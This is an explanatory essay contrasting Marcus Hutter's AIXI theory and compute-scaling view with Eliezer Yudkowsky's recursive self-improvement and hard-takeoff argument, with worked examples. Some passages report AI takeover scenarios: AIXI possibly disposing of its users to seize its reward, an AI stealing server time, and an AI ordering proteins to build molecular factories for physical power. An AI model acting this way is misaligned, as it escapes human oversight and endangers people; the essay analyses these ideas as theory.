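# Hutter and Yudkowsky on whether machine intelligence grows with added computing power or through self-improvement

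## What the disagreement is about

Marcus Hutter and Eliezer Yudkowsky are theorists of artificial intelligence who have given different accounts of how machines might become far more intelligent than people. Their accounts differ on whether machine intelligence will grow roughly in step with computing power or could outpace it. Hutter is a computer scientist known for a mathematical theory of the best possible general agent. Lex Fridman introduces him as a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind in the *Marcus Hutter* episode of his podcast. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley and has written since the 1990s about machines that improve their own design.

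Hutter argues that a best possible agent, which he calls AIXI, exists as a mathematical object, and that real programs can come closer to it as they get more *compute* (the amount of computation available to them). In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) writes that an *intelligence explosion*, a rapid rise of machine intelligence far beyond the human level, seems implausible on a fixed amount of compute, even if the algorithms improve.

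Yudkowsky argues that AI systems could improve AI systems, and that the improved systems could then make the next improvements, a process known as *recursive self-improvement*. If the returns on cognitive reinvestment are high enough, intelligence could explode before anyone has built a new chip factory. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) centres on this condition.

Hutter and Yudkowsky are not known to have debated this question, so any contrast between their views has to be drawn from works they wrote separately and for different purposes. Hutter cites Yudkowsky, and he spoke at the 2009 Singularity Summit, which was run by Yudkowsky's institute, then under an earlier name. The New Atlantis (2009) covered his talk there on the foundations of intelligent agents. According to Yudkowsky, Hutter and the institute's staff also had some discussion of a different question,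 whether AIXI would get rid of its users and seize control of its own reward. Yudkowsky wrote that Hutter had come to see that it would. Hutter, through an intermediary, denied ever having said so and called these mainly open questions.

### Agents, data and compute

In Hutter's theory and in much of AI research, an *agent* is anything that receives observations and chooses actions. Its *environment* is whatever it observes and acts upon. After each action, the environment returns a new observation and a numerical *reward*, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over its lifetime. For a program playing an unfamiliar video game, the picture on the screen is the observation, a button press is the action, and the points are the reward.

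Such a program has to find out how the game works (what each button does, which objects are dangerous), which is called *learning*. It also has to choose a good sequence of button presses based on what it has found out so far, which is called *planning*.

Some problems, such as chess, consist almost entirely of planning. A chess program starts with the rules, and Hutter points out that searching every line of play to the end of the game would in principle give a perfect strategy. That search is far too large to carry out. Opening a safe with an unknown four-digit code takes almost no planning, but thinking can't reveal the code, so the agent has to try up to 10,000 combinations.

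Learning needs data, the observations the agent has gathered, and planning needs compute. (Learning also takes compute, to process the data.) Hutter separates data from compute with a thought experiment about speed. If the environment runs faster while the agent stays as it is, more information reaches the agent between actions, so its decisions are better informed, provided that it has enough compute left to process that information. If the agent runs faster instead, it gets less information per unit of its own time but can think longer about each observation, which should also improve its decisions.

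Hutter suspects that an agent with little compute can search through only so much information, and that an agent with little information can gain only so much from extra thinking, though he says the second limit is "much less clear". The second limit matters a good deal because a machine that improves itself in a week of very fast thought has plenty of compute but only a week's worth of new data.

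*Kolmogorov complexity* measures how simple or complicated an environment is. The complexity of any object, written $K$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A program of a few dozen characters can print a string of a million binary digits that alternates between 0 and 1, so the string's $K$ is a few hundred bits at most. A string that records a million tosses of a fair coin almost certainly has a $K$ close to a million. This is because fewer than $2^{999{,}980}$ programs are more than 20 bits shorter than the string, so they can produce fewer than one in a million of the $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible strings. Changing the programming language shifts $K$ by no more than a constant. No program can compute $K$ for every object, and Hutter's theory uses $K$ to give simpler environments more weight, so AIXI is incomputable too. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial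 Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) presents AIXI as a mathematical model of a superintelligent agent.

### Good's argument

The idea of an intelligence explosion is older than either man's work. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, set it out in a single paragraph of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). The philosopher David Chalmers later filled in the steps, and Chalmers (2016), in *The Singularity*, a reprint of an article from 2010, gives them in roughly this form:

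1. Suppose that people build an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses every human being in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The machine is therefore better at designing machines than people are, and can design one more intelligent than any that people can design.
4. People designed the machine itself. It can therefore design a machine more intelligent than itself.
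5. The same reasoning applies to the new machine, and to the one after that.
6. If every machine does what it is able to do, a sequence of ever more intelligent machines follows.

I. J. Good thought the intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. He guessed that the first ultraintelligent machine would contain vast artificial neural circuitry, but declined to guess what principles later ones would devise, since machines would be designing them. In a passage that Vernor Vinge quotes in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, which did not happen. Vinge also includes a proviso that many quotations omit, that the machine is the last invention people need to make only if it is docile enough to tell them how to control it.

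Good's argument has two weaknesses. He compares his machine with any one person, "however clever", but a large community of researchers designs the machines, and a machine could outdo each member without outdoing the community. (Ray Solomonoff, whose model comes next, listed the two as separate milestones.) The more serious weakness is that steps 3 to 6 imply that each machine is better than the last but don't establish by how much. If the first machine is one unit better than its makers, the second is half a unit better than the first, the third is a quarter of a unit better than the second, and so on, then the machines keep improving forever but never get more than two units ahead of their makers.

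The argument therefore depends mainly on a premise about the size of the steps. Chalmers calls this premise the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Yudkowsky quotes him calling this the key issue, and treats it as a question of quantity, asking whether a machine can get *sustained* returns from using its improvements to make further ones. Good's paragraph doesn't address that question.

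### The speed version

A second argument runs on speed alone. Hutter calls it the most compelling argument for a *singularity*, by which he means an infinite change in finite time. He credits it to Solomonoff, a founder of the theory behind Kolmogorov complexity, and quotes it in the short form that Yudkowsky gave it in 1996. Computing speed doubles every two years. Suppose that AI systems as capable as human researchers take over the research, and that they run on the computers they design. After two years their speed has doubled, so they get through the next two years' worth of work in one. The doubling after that takes six months, then three, and so on. The total is

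$$2 + 1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \dots = 4 \text{ years.}$$

Infinitely many doublings fit into four years. After ten, the machines run 1,024 times as fast as at the start, and about a day and a half remains.

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, had worked out a more careful version, with a slower start. He took the cost of computing to halve every four years. Let $c$ be the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, with $c = 1$ for the human community at the start. Let $x$ be the computing power a dollar buys, also 1 at the start, and let $R$ be the yearly spending on artificial researchers, in units such that $R = 1$ buys the equal of the whole human community in a year at the starting price. Then

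$$\frac{dc}{dt} = Rx, \qquad \frac{d \ln x}{dt} = Ac, \qquad A = \frac{\ln 2}{4}.$$

The left-hand equation describes money turning into researchers. The right-hand one makes computing get cheaper at a rate proportional to the number of researchers, with $A$ set so that a community of constant size doubles $x$ every four years. Together they give

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \frac{A(c^2 - 1)}{2} + R.$$

Because growth depends on the square of $c$, the community reaches infinite size at a finite date for any positive spending. Solomonoff calculated that this would take about four and a half years at $R = 1$, eleven at $R = 0.1$, and twenty-one and a half at $R = 0.01$. He did not take the infinity literally. He wrote that infinities in science usually show that the equations are breaking down, and that the doubtful assumption here was that computing would keep getting cheaper exponentially. His more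 modest estimate was growth of a hundredfold or more within the eleven years.

The questionable premise in Yudkowsky's short form is that a doubling always takes two *subjective* years, meaning two years of work as the researchers experience it, however fast they run and however many doublings have gone before. Suppose chips get harder to improve, so that each doubling takes $d$ times as much work as the last. The series of doublings then takes $4/(2-d)$ years in total if $d$ is below 2. This gives the original four years when $d = 1$ and eight years when $d = 1.5$. At $d = 2$ the added difficulty cancels the added speed, so doublings keep arriving every two years and there is no singularity. A fixed delay also prevents a singularity. If every new generation of chips needs three months of factory building that no amount of thinking can shorten, doublings can never come less than three months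 apart. Growth could still be extremely fast, but it would be no faster than exponential.

The economist Robin Hanson (1996) replied on the Extropians mailing list that Yudkowsky needed a more detailed argument for the two subjective years, and that computer power is not the same as smartness. Yudkowsky later conceded problems with the series but hardly changed his conclusion. In a later mailing-list post, Yudkowsky (1998) called the series an illustration of positive feedback and "not a technical argument", and said that nothing justified continuing the doublings forever. He also considered it a pessimistic projection, and complained that it left out gains in intelligence as opposed to speed.

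Yudkowsky returned to the premise in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, asking what would happen if Intel's engineers had to work with computers from 1998. He thought it would be "way off base" to expect their progress to fall back to its 1998 level. This suggests that faster computers have so far done little to speed up the design of faster computers. It doesn't refute the series, though, because Intel's engineers think at human speed whatever computers they use, and the series begins only once the researchers themselves run on the chips.

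### Common ground

Both men accept that machines could become far more intelligent than people. Hutter finds no good argument that humans are near the top of the possible range of intelligence, and he considers much more intelligent machines plausible. He predicts that this century may see a technological explosion that deserves the name singularity, but he is unsure whether it would be an explosion of intelligence or only of speed. Yudkowsky similarly distinguishes the thesis of an intelligence explosion from that of a general economic or technological speed-up.

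Hutter also expects self-improvement. He answers "Likely yes" to the question of whether agents that fall short of AIXI would improve themselves, since doing so helps them increase their reward. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), which he co-wrote, describes how a system that has upgraded itself becomes better at finding further upgrades, and how an intelligence explosion may follow if the pace increases. The works it cites for this include one by Hutter and one by Yudkowsky. Both men also expect advanced agents to want more compute. Hutter argues that competition would favour agents that try to acquire it, and Yudkowsky that more resources and better thinking serve almost any goal.

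Hutter and Yudkowsky disagree most plainly about what could happen if hardware stayed fixed. In his 1998 post, Yudkowsky claimed that humanity's existing resources would suffice for a singularity, even with no technical progress in any field but his own. Hutter writes that an intelligence explosion on fixed compute seems implausible, in a passage about a society of software minds that he expects to go on producing inventions and fashions much as ours does. Neither derives his claim. Hutter offers a judgement of plausibility, and Yudkowsky said he believed in the singularity because he thought he could personally bring it about.

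By 2013 Yudkowsky was treating the size of the returns on self-improvement as an open problem. The explosion he sketched that year starts when an AI rewrites its own software, or buys or steals time on far more servers. Extra compute can therefore start the process in his account as well as in Hutter's, but in Yudkowsky's the AI acquires it itself.

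## Hutter's position: a best possible agent, approached as compute grows

Hutter's position starts from a definition of intelligence. In his 2012 overview, he complained that AI researchers had no agreed definition and mostly avoided looking for one, which made it hard to tell whether one general system was better than another. In 2007, he and Shane Legg, a doctoral student of his who later co-founded DeepMind, had proposed defining intelligence as how well an agent performs across a large range of environments. AIXI is the agent that does best by this measure, and Hutter's claims about compute concern how closely real programs can approach it.

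### The universal intelligence score

To turn the words into a number, Legg and Hutter average an agent's reward over all environments that a computer could simulate, giving simpler environments more weight. For an agent with policy $\pi$ (a rule that picks an action for every possible history), the *universal intelligence score* is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi .$$

The sum runs over every computable environment $\mu$. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in $\mu$ over its lifetime, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, so each extra bit of complexity halves the environment's weight, and ten extra bits reduce it to about a thousandth.

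Suppose a toy world has only three environments. In each, an agent makes twenty presses, choosing between two buttons each time. Exactly one button is correct at each press, and choosing it earns a twentieth of a point. One agent always presses left. The other looks for patterns and presses the wrong button a few times before it finds them. The complexities in the table are made up to keep the arithmetic simple; real ones would be much larger.

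| Environment | $K$ | Weight | Reward, always left | Reward, pattern-seeker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant: left always pays | 2 | 1/4 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Alternating: left, right, left, right, ... | 3 | 1/8 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| One-in-four: right, right, right, left, and repeat | 5 | 1/32 | 0.25 | 0.8 |

The two scores are

$$\Upsilon(\text{always left}) = \tfrac14(1) + \tfrac18(0.5) + \tfrac1{32}(0.25) \approx 0.320,$$

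$$\Upsilon(\text{pattern-seeker}) = \tfrac14(0.9) + \tfrac18(0.9) + \tfrac1{32}(0.8) \approx 0.363.$$

The pattern-seeker gets the higher score even though it does worse in the simplest environment. Its largest gain in reward, 0.55, comes in the one-in-four environment, but this adds only 0.017 to its score because that environment has a small weight. Its smaller gain of 0.4 in the alternating environment adds 0.05.

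The real score sums over infinitely many environments, including ones that contain other agents, and it is incomputable because $K$ is. Its use is mostly conceptual. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose fourteen authors include Hutter and Legg, uses the score to treat intelligence as a continuum, with human-level AI some way along it and AIXI at the far end, rather than as a literal measure.

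### The AIXI equation

AIXI interacts with its environment in steps numbered from 1 to $m$, where $m$ is the end of its life. At step $k$ it has seen all the observations $o$ and rewards $r$ from earlier steps, and it picks its next action $a_k$ as follows:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \big[r_k + \cdots + r_m\big] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1..a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1..o_mr_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

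This formula is easiest to read from the right-hand end, which describes the learning. $U$ is a universal machine, a computer that can run any program. Each program $q$ is a candidate for the environment. It takes the agent's actions as input and prints the resulting observations and rewards. The last sum covers every program that prints one particular sequence of observations and rewards, and it gives a program of $\ell(q)$ bits the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$. By step $k$, part of the sequence has already happened, and AIXI learns only by dropping the programs that contradict that part from the sum.

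The term in square brackets is the total reward in one possible future, from now until the end of the agent's life. The formula multiplies it by the sum on its right, which is the total weight of the programs that would produce that future.

AIXI plans with the maxima and sums on the left, working backward from its last action. For each history that could lead up to that action, it averages over what the environment might return and picks the action with the highest average. It then goes back one step and picks the best action there, assuming it will choose its last action in the way just described. Continuing back to step $k$ gives the action to take now. AIXI's *horizon*, the number of future steps it takes into account, is therefore its entire remaining life. The maxima and sums have to alternate because a later action can depend on what AIXI observes before taking it. If all the maxima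 came before all the sums, AIXI would have to commit to a fixed list of actions for life.

Suppose that in the toy world $U$ has just three programs, one for each environment, with lengths 2, 3 and 5. On the first press, left is rewarded in the constant and alternating environments, which together have weight 3/8, and right is rewarded only in the one-in-four environment, which has weight 1/32, so AIXI presses left. If it gets no reward, only the one-in-four program is left and AIXI makes no more mistakes. If it gets a reward, the one-in-four program is ruled out, and AIXI presses left again because the constant program has twice the weight of the alternating one. The result of this second press shows which of the two is running.

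AIXI therefore misses no presses in the constant environment and one in each of the others, which gives it a score of about 0.398. An agent that knew from the start which environment it was in would score 0.406.

In the toy world, the agent has no reason to try a button just to learn from it, because pressing either one shows which button gives the reward. Usually some actions reveal more than others. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2020, Hutter gave the example of two medical treatments whose effectiveness is unknown. Trying the less promising one may reduce reward now, but it scores higher in the equation if the information adds more reward later than was lost. How much AIXI explores follows from the weights and the long horizon, so it doesn't have to be set separately.

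### The sense in which AIXI is optimal

AIXI earns the highest expected total reward averaged over all computable environments with the weights above, which are known as the universal prior. Genewein and colleagues stress that AIXI is optimal in this sense and doesn't earn the most in every environment. For example, an agent that starts by alternating earns 1 in the alternating environment, where AIXI earns 0.95. But it loses a press in each of the other two environments, so its overall score is lower than AIXI's, at about 0.392.

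AIXI is optimal in this sense almost by definition. It maximises the same weighted average that the score measures, so an agent built with different weights would also come first if the score used those weights. The theorem gives no reason to think the weights are good. To justify them, Hutter relies on Ockham's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations, and on proofs that a predictor with these weights makes few mistakes.

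AIXI is also optimal only in its use of data. In the 2020 interview, Hutter said that it takes infinite time to produce one action, while "the world continues whether you want it or not". AIXI would be the best agent to have only if an oracle supplied each action within 100 milliseconds.

The learning half of the equation cannot be computed. The last sum runs over infinitely many programs. Some of them run forever without printing the next reward, and no general method can tell these from programs that are just slow. The planning half is computable for a fixed horizon, but the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of steps.

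Hutter describes AIXI as "limit-computable". A real program can guess AIXI's next action by running many candidate programs for a limited time, then revise the guess as it runs more of them for longer. The guesses eventually settle on the right action, but nobody can tell from the guesses so far whether they have settled.

### The choice of universal machine

The equation does not specify which universal machine $U$ to use. As with programming languages, a different choice shifts every complexity by at most a constant, but in the toy world a shift of two bits is enough to change the agents' ranking. If the complexities were 1, 5 and 5 instead of 2, 3 and 5, the agent that always presses left would outscore the pattern-seeker, 0.523 to 0.503, instead of scoring below it.

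Jan Leike, then Hutter's doctoral student, and Hutter proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that the problem can get arbitrarily bad. An odd choice of machine does little harm in pure prediction, because a predictor that starts with strange weights sees its mistakes and corrects them, and the number of extra mistakes stays below a constant. But an agent sees only the consequences of the actions it takes, so a false belief about an action it never tries can last forever.

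Their main construction, the *dogmatic prior*, exploits this. Pick any policy that a computer can follow, however silly, and a small number $\varepsilon$, say 0.1. Now choose a universal machine that spreads its weight as follows:

- A weight of 1/2 goes to a trap. As long as the agent follows the policy, the trap behaves exactly like the usual mixture of all environments. After the first deviation it pays nothing, forever.
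- A weight of $\varepsilon/2$, here 0.05, goes to the usual mixture itself.

The trap then has 10/11 of the total weight. Deviating from the policy has an expected reward of at most 1/11, or about 0.091, because the trap then gives no reward and the usual mixture gives at most 1. If the agent expects more than 0.1 from following the policy, it does so. It never finds out that it could have done better, because the trap and the usual mixture make identical predictions while it follows the policy, so their relative weights never change.

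Leike and Hutter apply this to a task in which the agent earns a point for each bit it predicts correctly. A policy that gets every third bit right earns an average of 1/3 of a point per bit. AIXI with a dogmatic prior for that policy will keep following it, and so earn less than an agent that guesses at random, which averages 1/2.

So an AIXI built on one machine can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible score on another, and any computable policy, including doing nothing, comes arbitrarily close to the highest possible score on some machine. Leike and Hutter also show that an older result Hutter had listed in AIXI's favour does not set it apart. The result was that no other agent does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in some. They show that the same is true of every policy, because for any policy one can construct environments that reward it and punish its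 rivals. They conclude that AIXI is "a relative theory", dependent on the choice of machine.

Five years later, in the 2020 interview, Hutter still called AIXI completely and uniquely defined, with no parameters to control. That is fair once somebody has fixed the machine, but the choice of machine is itself an important parameter.

Leike and Hutter acknowledge that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, but they don't know how to rule out unnatural machines in general. One could require that a machine and some standard machine can each run the other's programs with only a short translator, but the dogmatic machine can pass this test. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it needs at most 4 extra bits to run the standard machine's programs. The translator in the other direction has to contain a description of the policy, which is also short for a policy such as doing nothing. Somebody would also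 have to choose the standard machine. Markus Müller had earlier tried to single out natural machines by how easily they simulate one another, but his attempt failed because the distribution he was looking for doesn't exist.

Changing the agent works better. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp adds deliberate exploration to a Bayesian agent like AIXI, and its average performance approaches the best achievable one on any universal machine. But it has to take exploratory actions that, by its own estimate, are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds, because an agent can meet it by walking into a trap it can't leave. If nothing in the trap earns much reward, the best achievable performance there is easy to reach.

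Genewein and colleagues concede that the choice of machine may matter in practice, and suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training an approximate universal predictor on it. The starting weights would then come from the world people care about. This looks like the most practical of the proposals, but the agent would no longer start with only a preference for simplicity.

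The objection also implies a limit on what compute can do for such an agent. More compute can bring an approximation closer to AIXI on a given machine, but if the machine is a bad one, the approximation gets closer to a bad agent.

### Approximations that improve with compute

An *anytime algorithm* gives better answers the longer it runs, and a user can stop it at any moment. The hope is to approach AIXI this way. According to Genewein and colleagues, some algorithms approximate AIXI from below and are guaranteed to improve as compute and running time increase, though they remain impractical.

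The classic computable version is AIXI*tl*, where $l$ is a limit on the length of programs and $t$ a limit on their running time per step. It works roughly like this:

1. Consider every program of at most $l$ bits that could serve as an agent. Each must output an action together with an estimate of the reward it expects to earn.
2. Search through all proofs up to some maximum length. Keep a program only if one of the proofs shows that it never overestimates its own prospects.
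3. At each step of the agent's life, run every remaining program for at most $t$ units of time.
4. Take the action of the program with the highest estimate.

The proofs exclude programs that overestimate their own reward. Without them, a program that always predicted the maximum reward would be chosen in every round, whatever actions it took. The resulting agent is at least as good, by this measure, as any other agent within the same limits whose estimates have a short enough proof that they are not too high. Even an excellent program is excluded if it has no such proof.

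There are about $2^l$ programs of length up to $l$, so each decision takes on the order of $t \cdot 2^l$ operations, in addition to the one-time search for proofs. If $l$ is 100 bits, less than 13 characters of text, and $t$ is a billion operations, one decision takes about $10^{39}$ operations. A computer that performs $10^{18}$ operations per second would need about 40 trillion years to make it. In the 2020 interview, Hutter said that AIXI*tl* would need far more resources than anybody would ever have.

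The formula also shows how little added compute helps by this route. Each additional bit of program length doubles the compute required, so a computer a thousand times faster can only consider programs that are ten bits longer. If every ten bits brought the same improvement, ability would grow linearly while the compute required grew exponentially. Nobody knows whether each extra bit helps equally, but the general pattern agrees with Genewein and colleagues, who write that brute-force approximations need very rapidly growing compute for linear gains in intelligence.

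In 2011, Joel Veness, Hutter and colleagues published MC-AIXI-CTW, an agent that runs on ordinary computers. It replaces both halves of the equation. Instead of considering all programs, it uses context tree weighting, a data compression method that predicts the next bit from the most recent ones. The method averages over many ways of taking the recent past into account, giving more weight to the simpler ones. Instead of searching through all futures, the agent simulates a sample of them and concentrates on the actions that have looked promising so far, a technique that had recently transformed computer Go.

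The same agent learned noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker (a miniature poker game) and a version of Pac-Man by trial and error, without being given the rules. In 2012 Hutter was excited about this and thought it finally answered the criticism that his work was only a theory. He thought it would be "sensational" if a single algorithm learned the hundreds of other arcade games from the 1980s, and he considered this feasible for a variant of the agent. By 2020 he described the results as successes on small toy problems.

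More compute can also fail to help this agent. Suppose it looks back over only two presses in the one-in-four environment, where the rewarded button cycles through right, right, right, left. After two rewarded presses on the right, it can't tell whether right or left will bring the next reward. It will miss at least one reward in four on average, whether it simulates a thousand futures or a billion. Letting it look back over three presses solves the problem. Hutter accordingly named long-term memory, along with smarter planning, among the extensions the agent needed.

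Genewein and colleagues accept that universal AI theory has arguably not been the main driver of modern AI, but they see a connection to large language models. During training, a language model gives a probability $p$ to the word that actually comes next and pays a penalty of $-\log_2 p$ bits. A compression program that used the model would need about the same number of bits to store the word. Training a model to predict text is therefore training it to compress text, and AIXI's learning half is a form of ideal compression. (Hutter has long pushed this idea. In 2006 he launched a prize for compressing part of Wikipedia, and in 2020 he raised the prize money from 50,000 to 500,000 euros.)

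On this view, training a huge model on internet text is a rough approximation of universal prediction that gets better with scale, and following the AIXI recipe would mean adding explicit planning. Genewein and colleagues call their arguments "neither complete nor conclusive", but the arguments do bring the theory closer to systems that people build. Genewein and colleagues don't say how fast ability should rise as compute is added.

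### What Hutter claims about compute

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Hutter wrote that more compute helps only if the algorithm uses it well. His later statements, even the blunter ones, depend on the same condition. On the Lex Fridman Podcast he said that an agent based on AIXI, given enough compute, would learn the rules of chess by playing and eventually play perfectly, "problem solved". He also said that he had solved general intelligence in theory, though not in practice. In both remarks he assumes that the right algorithm is available and only the compute to run it is missing. He isn't claiming that adding computers to existing software will produce superintelligence.

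When asked in the same interview about the criticism that AIXI ignores computation, Hutter replied that a notion of intelligence without computational limits was extremely useful, that a good one with such limits would be even more useful, and that nobody had managed to produce one in "an even halfway satisfactory manner". His theory defines an endpoint and supports the idea that compute can bring programs closer to it. But it has no law relating an amount of compute to an amount of intelligence, which is a serious gap when asking whether intelligence grows with compute.

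*From AGI to ASI* addresses the question of pace more directly, though with fourteen authors it is weaker evidence of Hutter's personal views than the papers he wrote alone. It considers how AI might develop after reaching roughly the level of a median human on most cognitive tasks. The authors set a high bar for superintelligence, illustrated by a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. They discuss four routes to such a system, which could all operate at once: more compute and data, new kinds of algorithm, large collectives of AI agents, and recursive self-improvement. They find no clear reason for progress to stop near the human level, but they leave open how much various bottlenecks would slow it down.

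Genewein and colleagues measure the inputs in *effective compute*, which treats a better algorithm that halves the computation a task needs as equivalent to doubling the hardware. They estimate that over the past decade, computing power per dollar grew by a factor of 1.5 a year, spending on hardware by a factor of 2.5, and the efficiency of algorithms by a factor of 3. Multiplied together, these give yearly growth in effective compute of 11.25 times, which they round down to 10.

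If effective compute grows tenfold every year, the effect on ability depends on the returns to compute. Ability would rise by the same amount each year if it grows with the logarithm of effective compute, but tenfold each year if it is proportional to effective compute. According to the paper, the actual relationship could be either of these or anything in between, and recursive self-improvement could in principle make growth faster still.

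Like Hutter in 2012, they are clear that raw compute is not enough. They write that giving brute-force search more compute fails in virtually every field beyond toy problems, including chess, and that advances come from searching more efficiently. Their best argument for scaling avoids this difficulty. Once a human-level system exists, more compute can run millions or billions of copies of it, each much faster than a person. No single copy would be more intelligent than before, but they find it hard to deny that the whole would count as superintelligent. They see the main question about this route as whether compute can keep growing for long enough. The argument depends on first having a human-level system and on the copies working together well, which they treat as a separate research problem.

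Hutter's theory gives only limited support to his most distinctive claim, that an intelligence explosion on fixed compute "seems implausible". A computer with fixed memory and a fixed time for each decision can run only a finite number of different programs, so at least one of them must have the highest score, and improvement on that computer cannot go beyond it. But the best program could be slightly or enormously better than today's software, and if it is enormously better, there is plenty of room for an explosion.

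The estimates that Hutter co-signed in 2026 suggest that there is considerable room for algorithms to improve on fixed hardware. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year while hardware stayed fixed, effective compute would grow almost 60,000-fold in a decade. But those improvements came from a growing number of human researchers with ever more hardware for their experiments, so they might have been much slower on fixed compute. A steady threefold gain each year is also not an explosion, which would require the gains to accelerate.

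## Yudkowsky's position: intelligence that improves itself

Human researchers have made software steadily better, but their brains have stayed the same while they did it. Yudkowsky argues that progress would look very different if the researchers improved too. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, reprint a long exchange of blog posts from 2008 in which he made this case. (*Foom* is slang for a very rapid rise in an AI's abilities.)

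### Improving the improver

In the 2008 posts, Yudkowsky distinguishes the things that get better from the process that makes them better. Natural selection has produced ever more complicated organisms, but the organisms have hardly ever changed how natural selection works, with cells, DNA and sex as his exceptions. Similarly, scientists build on earlier science with brains that nobody has redesigned. Writing and the scientific method help people think, but he considers their effect on the brain itself comparatively shallow. An AI that fully understood its own source code could change every part of the process by which it makes improvements.

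Suppose an improvement to a program takes 100 hours of work and makes the program 10% faster at its job. If human engineers do the work, and each improvement is as hard as the last, an improvement arrives every 100 hours. If the program's job is to improve itself, the second improvement takes 91 hours, the third takes 83, and the thirtieth takes about 6. Each improvement requires the same amount of work in both cases, but the program gets through it faster each time. Yudkowsky calls this folding the curve in on itself. He therefore distrusts forecasts that extend a graph of past progress over time, because such a graph shows how fast people with unchanging brains did the work.

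As with Yudkowsky's series of chip doublings, there is no acceleration if improvements get harder to find as fast as the program gets better at finding them. The program also has to be able to find the first improvement. Yudkowsky compares a weak AI to a chimpanzee told to rewrite its own brain. By 2013, he expected self-improving systems either to get stuck without outside help or to break through and accelerate, with only a narrow range in between improving slowly and steadily.

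### The argument of 2013

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* turns this into a question about investment. An AI can spend cognitive work on getting more hardware, faster hardware or better algorithms, and each of these lets it do more cognitive work. The *returns on cognitive reinvestment* are how much further cognitive ability it gets for what it spends. The very fast rise that Yudkowsky defends, which he calls a hard takeoff, rests on four premises:

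1. An AI can make major gains by doing better computer science than the people who built it.
2. It can make large gains with the compute it already has, or with compute it can get quickly, so it doesn't have to wait for new chip factories.
3. It can keep reinvesting these gains until it is far better than people at solving problems.
4. It can turn this advantage into great power in the physical world, starting from existing human technology.

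Yudkowsky supports the first premise partly by pointing to the brain's limitations. Human brains evolved largely to outwit other humans, and most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, so he sees a lot of room for better designs. He also cites chess programs. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, ran at 11.8 billion operations per second by his figures and was rated about 2,700. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, was rated 3,202 at 2.4 billion operations per second. With a fifth of the compute, it would be expected to score about 95% of the points in a match against Deep Blue. This is good evidence that algorithms can matter more than hardware, but human programmers found those algorithms, and chess is a narrow field.

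The second premise matters because quick returns compound. If an AI can multiply its ability by 1.001 in an hour and reinvest the gain every hour, its ability grows more than 6,000-fold in a year, far more than from an investment that multiplies it by 100 in a year. Yudkowsky therefore expects an AI to rewrite code and rent servers long before it builds factories. His 1996 argument relied on Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, but by 2013 he no longer thought it would play much of a role.

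Yudkowsky's example for the fourth premise is an AI that learns to predict how proteins fold, orders custom proteins by email and uses them to build molecular factories. DeepMind's AlphaFold has since predicted the structures of many proteins, but no molecular factories have followed. This doesn't refute the premise, because AlphaFold is a specialised program with no plans of its own, but it shows that predicting structures isn't enough to produce them.

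The third premise is the hardest to establish, and most of the paper concerns it. Yudkowsky writes that the period between the start of sustained self-improvement and superintelligence might last anywhere from seconds to years. He also thinks the process could start well below the level of Good's ultraintelligent machine. His median guess for the starting point is somewhere between an improved version of existing automatic programming tools and a machine that matches the mathematician John von Neumann but thinks faster and pursues many lines of work at once. He says this guess rests mostly on ignorance.

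### The comparison with a chain reaction

Yudkowsky explains the third premise with a nuclear reactor. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, and some of these split further atoms. The multiplication factor $k$ is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to in this way. Small differences in $k$ around 1 add up over many generations. Starting from 1,000 neutrons:

| $k$ | After 1,000 generations | After 10,000 generations |
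| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9994 | 549 | 2 |
| 1.0006 | 1,822 | about 403,000 |

In a nuclear explosion, $k$ might be about 2.3, and 1,000 neutrons become more than 4 million in just ten generations.

For an AI, $k$ is the improvement it gets from each unit of improvement it reinvests. A value below 1 could still be very useful. At $k = 0.9$, one unit of improvement made by human engineers leads to another 0.9 units, then 0.81, and so on, for a total of ten units. But the AI only multiplies what people put in, so progress stops if they stop, whereas with $k$ above 1 it continues without them.

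The speed of the process also depends on how long a generation takes. The first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, had a $k$ of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes. The rise was this slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products. Without these delayed neutrons, $k$ would have been 0.9946, and the reaction would have died out. Fermi's team let it run for 28 minutes, enough for 14 doublings. If $k$ had been 1.0006 without the delayed neutrons, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second, and 14 doublings would have taken 1.4 seconds.

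Building a chip factory pays off only after a delay, like the delayed neutrons in a reactor, while rewriting code or renting servers has an effect almost at once. Yudkowsky's hard takeoff requires $k$ to be well above 1 from the fast improvements alone. If $k$ is above 1 only when the slow ones are included, growth continues but people have time to react.

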